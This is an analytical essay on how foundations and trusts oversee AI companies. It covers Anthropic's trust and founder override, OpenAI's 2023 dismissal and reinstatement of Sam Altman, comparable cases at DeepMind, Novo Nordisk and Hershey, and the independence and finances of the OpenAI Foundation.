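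| He loses his seat on the board | The Foundation can remove him | Four of the seven founders could keep him there |
| His supporters try to reverse the decision | They cannot appoint directors, and they cannot weaken Class N without the Foundation's consent | Founders and employees could overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The OpenAI Foundation has the stronger legal position at almost every step. However, it would seldom start the process, because the nine shared directors would be acting against a chief executive they already supervise. Anthropic's trustees do not run the company, so they may find it easier to disagree with its directors. But they need other people's votes to act on that disagreement, and the founders have a way to respond.

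### Is the trust too weak?

Mowshowitz thinks the trust resembles a body for good corporate governance more than one for AI safety. Its appointments support this view, since Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell have all held senior positions in large organisations but none is known for research on AI risk. Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus. People with their experience may be good at questioning a chief executive about costs, conflicts and unclear reports, but they seem less likely to notice that a technical argument for releasing a model is wrong.

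Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, called the trust innovative but urged Anthropic to go further. As members of Meta's Oversight Board, they naturally prefer its model of binding decisions and published reasons. They also wanted overseers to come from different parts of the world and to apply standards that a company cannot change when it finds them inconvenient. The trust chooses its own members, as they recommend, but it issues no rulings on Anthropic's models and publishes no decisions for outsiders to examine. Rulings and published decisions could be added without changing who elects the directors.

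Anthropic has defended the design mainly by comparing it with OpenAI's. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Unlike OpenAI's directors at the time, who had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, Anthropic's directors had to take stockholders' interests into account. Anthropic's trust was also a separate body that could influence the company only by choosing some of its directors.

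Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, agreed that the company wanted stability but thought a similar crisis was possible. Changes to the board since then support her view more than Israel's. When TheWrap interviewed her, the trust elected one of five directors, who could not have dismissed anybody alone. It now elects four of seven, and those four could dismiss the chief executive at a single meeting.

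The founders' newer defence is that somebody has to protect the mission from the stock market. They described themselves in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. They have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they would personally gain less from a rushed release than their shareholdings suggest. The prospectus warns that this structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of the stock, so investors who read it before buying shares will find it difficult to claim later that a costly delay surprised them.

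This is a good argument for protecting the founders from investors, but a weaker one for letting them overrule the trust. Unelected trustees can make mistakes, so it is reasonable to want a way to correct them. Seven founders are also more likely to care about AI safety than a hedge fund. But the trust matters most when the founders are wrong about a danger, and the override would then let them judge their own decision. It would be easier to defend if it also required the agreement of somebody who neither worked for Anthropic nor owned its shares.

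## Whether the power can be used: November 2023 and other tests

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of the company beneath it, and Anthropic's trust can replace four of Anthropic's seven directors. These rights give them formal control, but no certificate of incorporation can guarantee practical control, because other people may still be able to block or reverse their decisions.

Suppose the three directors whom the Tern Foundation elects dismiss Tern Labs' chief executive, and nobody can challenge the dismissal in court. The next morning, the cloud company that rents Tern its computers offers jobs to all 200 of Tern's engineers. Tern can replace ten engineers, but if 190 accept, it will no longer be able to build a model, even though the Foundation will still elect three of the five directors. Few engineers want to be among the last ten left, so once a majority seems ready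 to go, most of the others will follow. The Foundation must then either take the chief executive back or control a company with almost no engineers.

OpenAI's nonprofit board faced much the same choice in November 2023.

### The case against Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board had six members that month. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. A majority could add or remove directors, and the board answered only to itself, according to *Non-profit motives*, a press article from the time.

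The board could also dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer at least $300,000. However, the outside review that OpenAI commissioned also concluded that the board had this discretion.

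Four votes were a bare majority on the board of six. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and four votes would not have been enough on a board of nine. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified in October 2025 that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever, who believed the board should dismiss Altman, put her screenshots and stories into a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them. He used a disappearing email because he feared the memo would leak.

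Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal, but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She has also said that Altman did not tell the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

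Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She also described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest. He also said the board had given him little justification for dismissing him, Quartz (2026) reported.

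### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published an academic paper on how companies and governments can make their promises about AI believable. They compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude. Altman complained to her that criticism from a director would damage OpenAI, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating. According to Toner, he then lied to other directors to push her off the board.

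The quarrel mattered because the votes were close. If Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, his opponents would have had three of the six votes, too few to dismiss him.

Some people thought the paper was the real reason for the dismissal. Sutskever's testimony is evidence against this, at least in his own case. He remembered the paper mainly for praising Anthropic and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He told Altman at one point that he supported removing Toner, but he voted with her for the dismissal a few weeks later.

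### From dismissal to return

On November 16, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. The next day, while Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race, Sutskever told him on a video call that he had been fired and that the news was about to be announced. Altman asked, "How can I help?", according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, which took its account from a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

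The board's public statement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid". The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from OpenAI the same day. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computers, had almost no warning.

Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Phone records show that he spent more than twelve hours a day on calls, according to a New Yorker article that Mowshowitz (TheZvi) summarised in *OpenAI #16*. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

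On Saturday or Sunday the board spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied publicly that she had not arranged the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the others' support. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

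OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these qualified. Although she was speaking to people who worked at the company, her answer is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, because the nonprofit existed to make AI benefit humanity and OpenAI was only a means to that end.

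On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Murati had exchanged 78 messages with Altman in 14 hours. When he asked whether to send the board a letter from the staff, she told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

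The staff also had money at stake. Many were about to sell some of their shares to investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value early that year. If Altman and most of the researchers left, the buyers would have little reason to pay that price.

Late on November 21, the board agreed in principle to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not return to the board at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. The share sale later went ahead.

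The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the board had moved quickly and did not warn the people most affected, make a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board that month.

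Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and close associate of Musk, testified that she was most concerned that the investigators never told the public what had really happened. Sutskever had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, but said he was too far removed to judge its integrity.

### Did the board lack power?

One explanation for the reversal is that the nonprofit never really controlled OpenAI. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, noted that the employees who wanted Altman back all had a stake in the for-profit business. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* (2024), her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described the nonprofit's directors as part-time volunteers with perhaps no meaningful staff. The nonprofit had reported about $19 million in assets for 2022, and by the time of the interview investors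 valued the business at $157 billion.

Microsoft was confident of its position too. Zilis recalled Nadella saying during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. Nadella may have been reassuring Microsoft's shareholders after an important supplier had dismissed its chief executive. But Microsoft owned the computers OpenAI used and had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI's researchers could have carried on much of their work at Microsoft.

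However, the board kept its legal authority all week. No investor or judge overruled the directors, and they appointed two interim chief executives. Because Altman could not return without their agreement, they were able to keep one existing director on the board, keep Altman off it for a few months and get an investigation.

The staff never had to carry out their threat either, and some disliked the idea of working for Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed the letter because she thought Microsoft would care even less about safety and that Altman's return was the best way to hold OpenAI together. If many others felt the same way, fewer than 750 people might have left, but the directors would have had to take an enormous risk to find out.

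### Did it lack a public case?

The board accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples. Employees knew him and had just seen him make their shares valuable, while most of them hardly knew the independent directors. Murati testified that she wanted him back partly because the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She said OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

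Murati was probably the person who could have changed this. She had supplied much of the evidence, and the staff respected her. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her complaints had helped persuade the board. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind". Murati's defence is that her complaints were about management, and that she had asked Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her but had not necessarily wanted him to lose his job.

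The directors kept their plan secret because, if they had consulted widely, Altman might have heard about it and removed Toner, or persuaded one of the four to change sides. But secrecy also prevented them from testing the evidence and finding allies. Before the announcement, they needed to know whether Murati would publicly confirm what she had told them in private, but they seem to have chosen her as interim chief executive without finding out.

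The pressure continued after the dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023 Toner accused OpenAI of using an "intimidation tactic" to get Altman back. A company lawyer had suggested that directors could be breaching their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart. Such threats tend to discourage directors from speaking publicly when they need to say more.

It is hard to know how much a fuller explanation would have achieved. Most of the board's reasons have since become public through sworn testimony, and Altman is still chief executive. But the employees had to decide over one weekend, with a detailed account from Altman's side and almost nothing from the board. If even 200 of them had wanted to wait for the facts, Microsoft's offer would have been much less threatening.

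### Was it wrong?

The board might also have lost because it made a bad decision. The best evidence comes from Sutskever, who wrote the memo. He thought the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. He had believed what Murati told him and not checked it with the people involved, including the executive whose legal advice Altman had allegedly misreported. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had suggested several witnesses in the memo but knew of no director who had contacted them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

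This shows that the investigation was poor, but the complaints could still be true. Murati has since repeated the main ones under oath, describing events she saw herself, and testified that similar problems continued after Altman returned. Toner and McCauley also had direct experience of Altman leaving them uninformed. The journalist Kara Swisher had called the directors "a clod of a board". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, replied in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that every piece of later evidence had seemed to support the directors. Marcus seems closer to the truth about Altman's candour, but the board's handling of the dismissal is much harder to defend.

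A director could also be right about Altman and still be wrong to dismiss him, because the result depended on the staff. Suppose she rates OpenAI without Altman at 100 points for the mission, OpenAI with him at 60, and OpenAI's staff working for Microsoft at 20. If *p* is the chance that the staff stay, dismissing him and holding firm is worth

100*p* + 20(1 − *p*),

which is more than 60 only if *p* is above one half. Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, so dismissal would have looked like a good bet to him. After 750 signatures, *p* was close to zero. Taking Altman back was then the better choice, even for a director who still believed every page of the memo. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the board had been wrong about him.

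In November 2026 an interviewer asked Toner whether she would vote the same way again. She answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also said that if people's hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, "we're in pretty bad shape". That is a good argument for having an overseer, but it also applies to the board's own plan, which depended heavily on Murati.

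The board's failure to make a public case probably did the most damage, because the board could have prevented it. Microsoft's offer and the share sale would have made the dismissal damaging anyway. But if the board had secured Murati's support and had three examples it could publish, it might have kept enough of the staff to negotiate. Asking her for that support would at least have let the board find out sooner if she was going to refuse.

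### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, wanted an independent overseer. Its founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but Google never named the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once.

From about 2015, DeepMind's founders negotiated for a more independent legal structure. They considered a type used by nonprofits, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Under one plan, DeepMind would have become a "global interest company", with Google still funding it and holding rights to its technology. DeepMind's leaders told staff in 2021 that the talks had ended without an agreement, the Wall Street Journal reported that May.

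DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Google owned the company, so they were asking Google to give up control it had already paid for. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, but nearly all of its revenue came from other parts of Google's parent company. The founders could resign, but they could not take DeepMind's computers or existing research with them. Few other backers would have covered such losses without wanting control.

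The founders would have had a better chance before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. Google gave up little by promising an ethics board. It would have given up much more control by accepting a share that elected most of DeepMind's directors. Google might have refused to buy the company on those terms, but the founders would at least have known that before they signed.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge of both. The merger gave him more influence over Google's AI but did not put it under independent oversight.

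### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had much less trouble using its power in 2025. Through a holding company, it owns a little over a quarter of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. After the company's share price fell by more than half from its 2024 peak, the Foundation pushed for a change of chief executive, which Novo Nordisk announced in May.

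The Foundation then wanted a new board. The chair, Helge Lund, proposed adding some new directors and keeping others for continuity, but the Foundation wanted more change. In October, Lund and six other independent directors announced they would leave. At a special shareholders' meeting on November 14, the Foundation used its votes to elect their replacements, including its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who became chair of the company's board.

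Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive for 16 years, so staff and investors knew him, and he knew the business. The Foundation had its candidates ready before the old directors left. Novo Nordisk was also very profitable and did not need new money from investors that month. A scientist who disliked the change could find another job, but nobody offered to hire the whole workforce and continue making the company's drugs elsewhere.

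This is good evidence that a foundation can exercise real control over one of the world's largest companies. It is weaker evidence that a foundation can restrain one, because the Foundation replaced the board in order to make Novo Nordisk more successful. Other shareholders might have disagreed with the method or worried about Sørensen's independence, but they also wanted the share price to recover. They would have resisted far more if he had proposed to stop selling the company's best drug for a year because of a safety concern.

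### Pennsylvania stops the Hershey Trust

The Hershey Trust had almost the same share of the votes, about 77%, when it tried to sell the Hershey chocolate company in 2002. Milton Hershey had left his fortune to a school for poor children. The trustees wanted to diversify because more than half of the trust's wealth was in the company's stock. The state attorney general's office had reportedly encouraged them to do so.

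News of the planned sale came out in July. Employees, former pupils and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, campaigned against it, fearing that a buyer would close factories in the town. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to block the sale, and in September a judge temporarily halted it. The trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum company Wrigley.

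The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that cancelling the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. In their view, Fisher's intervention hurt the children the trust existed to benefit. But many residents thought Milton Hershey had meant to support the town as well as the school.

Fisher stopped a body with more than three-quarters of the votes from using them. This is partly reassuring for OpenAI, because California's attorney general could do the same if the Foundation tried to sell its control. But Fisher was also protecting jobs. If the OpenAI Foundation decided that closing a large part of the business was the safest course, an official might use the same powers to save jobs, which would keep the dangerous work going.

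### What made the difference

| | OpenAI, 2023 | DeepMind, 2015–2021 | Novo Nordisk, 2025 | Hershey, 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer's formal power | Complete | None; the founders were asking for it | About 77% of votes | About 77% of votes |
| Could staff leave and continue the work elsewhere? | Yes, at Microsoft | Only by starting again | No | No; they fought to keep their jobs |
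| Need for new money | Very high | Very high, all from Google | Low | Low |
| Overseer's preparation | A few weeks, in secret | Years of talks, but no other backer | New chair and directors ready | A buyer, but no answer to the town's fears |
| Result | The board gave way in five days | Google kept control | The Foundation replaced the board | The trustees gave up the sale |

OpenAI's board and the Hershey trustees had ample formal power and still lost, so formal power can't explain these results. Staff mattered most at OpenAI because the company's value depended largely on the future work of a few hundred people. A drug company, by contrast, keeps its patents and factories when employees resign.

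The staff's ability to leave also depends on someone being willing to hire them. If Microsoft had stayed neutral in 2023, OpenAI's employees could still have resigned, but they would have scattered among competitors or tried to raise money for a new company. The board would have had weeks to explain itself. An overseer should therefore worry most about a partner that has its own computers and a right to use the lab's technology.

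When a lab needs new money, investors who have no vote can still exercise a veto by declining to take part in the next funding round. An overseer is weakest just before a large share sale, when every employee can calculate what a dispute will cost, and stronger a month after the money has arrived.

Preparation is the only one of these conditions that the overseer largely controls. A well-prepared board would have a successor who had agreed to serve, reasons it could publish the same day, senior staff who would confirm those reasons, and enough money to run the company through several bad months. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had only the successor, and only briefly.

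None of these overseers forced an unwilling company to accept a large loss for safety. Novo Nordisk comes closest to a clear success, but its overseer wanted higher profits. The case for foundation control of AI therefore depends on a use of power that has no successful example here.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic compare now

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic now have far more money at stake than OpenAI's staff did in 2023. By the time of the Musk trial, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, about ten times its value in November 2023. Anthropic's employees hold a stake worth $232 billion, an average of almost $44 million each. If delaying a model cut Anthropic's share price by 20%, the average employee would lose nearly $9 million on paper. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, and some would accept that loss for a good reason, but an overseer would have to give them that reason quickly.

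The same wealth makes Microsoft's offer harder to repeat. Employees who leave keep the shares they have earned, but a mass departure would destroy much of the shares' value. Few companies could compensate thousands of people for losing tens of millions of dollars each. A rival could still hire the 50 researchers it most wanted. That might be enough to cripple a lab, but it would take longer than a weekend and give the overseer time to respond.

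Anthropic's employees may not have to threaten to leave to overrule the trust. If Mowshowitz has read the registration statement correctly, they can join the founders in voting to overrule it, and they could keep their jobs and shares. OpenAI's employees have no such vote, and in 2023 they needed Microsoft's help to defeat the board.

Anthropic raised over $107 billion in its November 2026 listing, so it depends less on new investors than it did before. Its trust can therefore order a costly delay more easily than it could in the months before the listing. This advantage will shrink as the company spends the money, and Anthropic is still unprofitable and has debts to repay. OpenAI has been preparing for its own listing, and a public dispute between its Foundation and its managers would be especially expensive during that period.

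Both companies also have large partners with their own computers and AI researchers. OpenAI has Microsoft, and Anthropic has Amazon and Google. A partner with a large stake loses money if the lab collapses, so it has a reason to seek a settlement. In 2023 Microsoft sought one that brought Altman back, because it thought he would best protect its investment. A future partner might support the overseer if the managers looked like the greater danger to the company, for example after a serious accident.

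OpenAI's present board seems unlikely to attempt anything similar. According to Olson's *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (2026), the board's new members have put the company under more pressure to produce returns for investors, and there is "little chance of another dramatic termination". Since she wrote, Paul Christiano has joined the Foundation's safety committee to add technical expertise, according to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He could help write the kind of explanation that the directors lacked in 2023, but not supply a new chief executive or persuade the staff to stay.

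Enforcing a smaller demand also takes less power. OpenAI's managers did not resist when the safety committee asked them to delay two models, presumably because a short delay threatened nobody's job and little of anyone's wealth. An overseer may therefore have practical control over a two-week delay but not a year-long one. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust could each estimate how long a delay it could enforce by asking senior staff, partners and lenders what they would do, before a dangerous model makes the question urgent.

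## Whether the overseer is independent of the company

An overseer strong enough to enforce a long delay may still not want one if its members think like the company's managers or gain from the company's growth. Its independence has four parts: people, money, appointments and social ties. Independence of people means that the members do not also direct the company or work for it. Financial independence means that neither they nor the body they govern gets richer when the company does. Independence of appointments means that the company cannot choose, block or remove them. Social ties are the hardest for outsiders to judge because they include old friendships, shared careers and hopes of a future job.

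### Two boards with mostly the same members

As of November 2026, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers. The commercial ties in the table come from Not For Private Gain, which compiled its list before Christiano joined in September. Most of the backgrounds come from Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

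| Foundation director | Background | On the company's board? | Commercial tie to OpenAI or its market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor, chair | Runs the AI company Sierra | Yes | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | Owns stakes in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | Yes | Quora's Poe service is a major customer |
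| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founded an infrastructure investment firm | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs the digital bank Nubank | Yes | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY | Yes | BNY is a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | Yes | None listed |
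| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Machine-learning professor | No | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | No | Joined after the list; worked at OpenAI until 2021 |

Some of these ties are more serious than others. BNY buys OpenAI's software, but delaying a new model by three months would hardly affect a large bank's profits. Sierra's products might improve more slowly if OpenAI held a model back. Ogunlesi's firm invests in data centres, which are worth more if AI companies keep expanding.

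OpenAI has promised California that most of the company's directors will be independent. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so eight could qualify under a definition that excludes only employees. Only three would qualify if any of the listed ties counted against a director. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company's board decides which definition to use for its own members. OpenAI has not published the one it uses.

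The shared directors have two sets of duties. On safety and security, both require them to consider only the mission, so the overlap creates little legal conflict there. The overlap is still a problem because they have to review their own decisions. Suppose they approve a budget in April that depends on releasing a model in June. If testers ask for a delay in May, the Foundation has to decide whether the June date was a mistake, and nine of its eleven directors will have approved that date.

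The conflict is sharper when the Foundation and the company want different things. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said whose shares it would use. At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion. If the company issued new shares, all its owners would share the cost, and the Foundation would lose roughly $10 billion. If the Foundation gave its own shares, it would lose the whole $43 billion and the other investors would lose nothing. The Foundation's directors should plainly prefer the first option, but nine of them would also be responsible for the company, whose investors would prefer the second. The public does not know whether the Foundation has its own lawyer for such questions.

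The 2025 agreements did little to reduce the overlap. California's memorandum gave OpenAI a year to ensure that "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, served only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" could mean that one of the existing shared directors had to leave the company's board. OpenAI instead added Christiano as a nonprofit-only director, and even its critics accept that this met the requirement. Without more appointments, four of the nine shared directors would have to give up their company seats for nonprofit-only directors to become a majority. At least two of the nine, D'Angelo and Nakasone, also sit on the safety committee.

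Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The training may help a director who is confused about which duty applies, but it will not help much if she understands her duty to the charity and doesn't want to vote against colleagues she will see at the company's next board meeting.

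### What Danish foundations show about distance

Denmark has the best evidence on whether a foundation should keep its distance from a company it controls, because foundations there own many large businesses. Researchers call these owners industrial foundations. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance" using several features that separate a foundation's leaders from the company's managers, including how much the membership of the two boards differs, and compared it with the companies' economic performance.

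Companies performed better when their foundation's board kept more distance from them, and the relationship held up in several statistical tests. Hansmann and Thomsen argued that a more distant board sees the company roughly as an outside owner would. It judges whether the results are good enough and is less concerned with defending last year's plans. This is only a correlation, and some of the causation could run the other way, since a successful company may find it easier to attract separate directors for each board. Still, it counts against the idea that a foundation needs to share most of its directors with a company to oversee it well.

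Commercial performance is an imperfect guide to safety. If Tern Labs, the invented company from earlier sections, spends $200 million on three months of tests, its performance looks worse that year even if the tests prevent a disaster. Harm to people outside the company may never show up in its accounts. Hansmann and Thomsen also thought that distance worked by helping foundation boards concentrate on profit, a focus that an AI overseer is supposed to resist. Distance might help a board concentrate on safety in the same way, but the board would need a measure of how safe the company's next model is, and nobody has one as clear as the profit figure a company reports every quarter.

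The Novo Nordisk Foundation, the best-known Danish example, is also less separate from its drug company than admirers suggest. Lars Rebien Sørensen has chaired both since November 2025, although the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported critics' view that the foundation, unlike OpenAI's, has a fully independent board. One shared chair is much less overlap than OpenAI's nine shared directors, but he holds the most influential seat on each board.

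### The American limit on business holdings

The United States has few comparable foundations to study, mainly because of a tax rule Congress passed in 1969. Some rich families had been putting their companies into foundations, taking the tax deduction and continuing to run the business. Congress also worried that foundation managers would pay more attention to the company than to charity.

Under the rule, a private foundation and its insiders may together own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Insiders include its directors, its major donors and their families. The limit rises to 35% if unrelated people have effective control of the company. A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift usually has five years to sell the excess. If it doesn't, it owes a tax of 10% of the excess value, and then 200% if it still doesn't sell. Since 2018 the rule has exempted a foundation that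 owns all of a business and receives all its profits, such as the one that owns the food company Newman's Own. OpenAI could not use this exemption, because outsiders own about three-quarters of the business.

The OpenAI Foundation is not subject to the 20% limit on private foundations because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity. Charities usually get that status by raising money from a broad public or by running something like a school or a hospital. OpenAI's nonprofit began as a research lab funded by donations and kept the status when it became the owner of a very large block of stock. If it were a private foundation, it would be far over the limit, which is based on votes for directors, because its Class N shares carry all of those votes.

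The rule would make the Foundation more independent financially, because it would probably have to sell much of its OpenAI stock and invest the money elsewhere. But it would also have to give up most of its votes. American law generally makes a foundation choose between being a charity and being a controlling owner, and an AI overseer of this kind has to be both. A better rule for this case would let the Foundation keep its Class N shares, which pay nothing, and require it to sell its ordinary stock gradually. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has said it will press the Foundation to diversify, though its stated worry is a crash in AI share prices.

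### A charity that owns $200 billion of the company

The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. These figures come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, and its article appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). After OpenAI raised money in March 2026, Not For Private Gain estimated the equity alone at $190 billion to $221 billion.

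If the stake is worth $200 billion and a safety delay lowers the company's value by 2%, the Foundation loses $4 billion on paper, four times what it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale giving. A director could favour the release without being greedy, because she could sincerely argue that $4 billion of medical research would do more for humanity than three months of extra tests.

OpenAI presents the Foundation's financial stake in the company as an advantage. Its website describes the equity as a way of "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth", and Taylor has argued that the Foundation will have more to give away as the company succeeds. That is true, but it also means the Foundation reduces its own budget whenever it orders a costly delay.

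The reply is that a very large holder can most easily wait. After losing $4 billion, the OpenAI Foundation would still have $196 billion, enough to give away $1 billion a year for almost two centuries. It has no shareholders asking for their money back, and it doesn't have to sell stock while the price is low. If the delay makes the product better, the price may recover before the Foundation wants to sell. Consistent with this, research by Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies borrowed less and survived longer than others. No director of the Foundation personally receives any of the $4 billion.

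A large stake can even encourage caution. Suppose releasing a model now risks an accident that would halve OpenAI's value, and waiting removes that risk. The accident would cost the Foundation $100 billion and the delay would cost it $4 billion, so it does better financially by waiting if the chance of an accident is above 4%. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss from releasing is only $1 billion, and the Foundation does better by going ahead. But if the same accident would also do $2 trillion of harm to everyone else, the public's expected loss is $20 billion, and the public should want the delay. The stake gives the Foundation a financial reason to prevent accidents that hurt OpenAI, but no financial reason to consider the harm to everyone else.

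The mission-only rule is supposed to deal with this. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the rule seems to bar directors from considering its $4 billion in any safety decision. But the Foundation spends its money on the mission, so a director can describe the same $4 billion as lost medical research. That makes it much harder to argue that she considered something the rule excludes.

The reply about waiting seems mostly right for a delay of a few weeks, because the loss would not affect any grant the Foundation plans to make this decade. It is less convincing for a decision that might permanently put OpenAI behind its competitors. The rights to further shares add to the pressure because they pay off only if OpenAI's value rises enormously. If such a rise began to look unlikely, they would lose value faster than ordinary stock.

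### The Foundation's grants

The Foundation has so far given away little of its wealth. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, about 0.02% of what it owned at the end of the year. In March 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", meaning preparation for the risks of more capable AI. It has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, but has not published a timetable.

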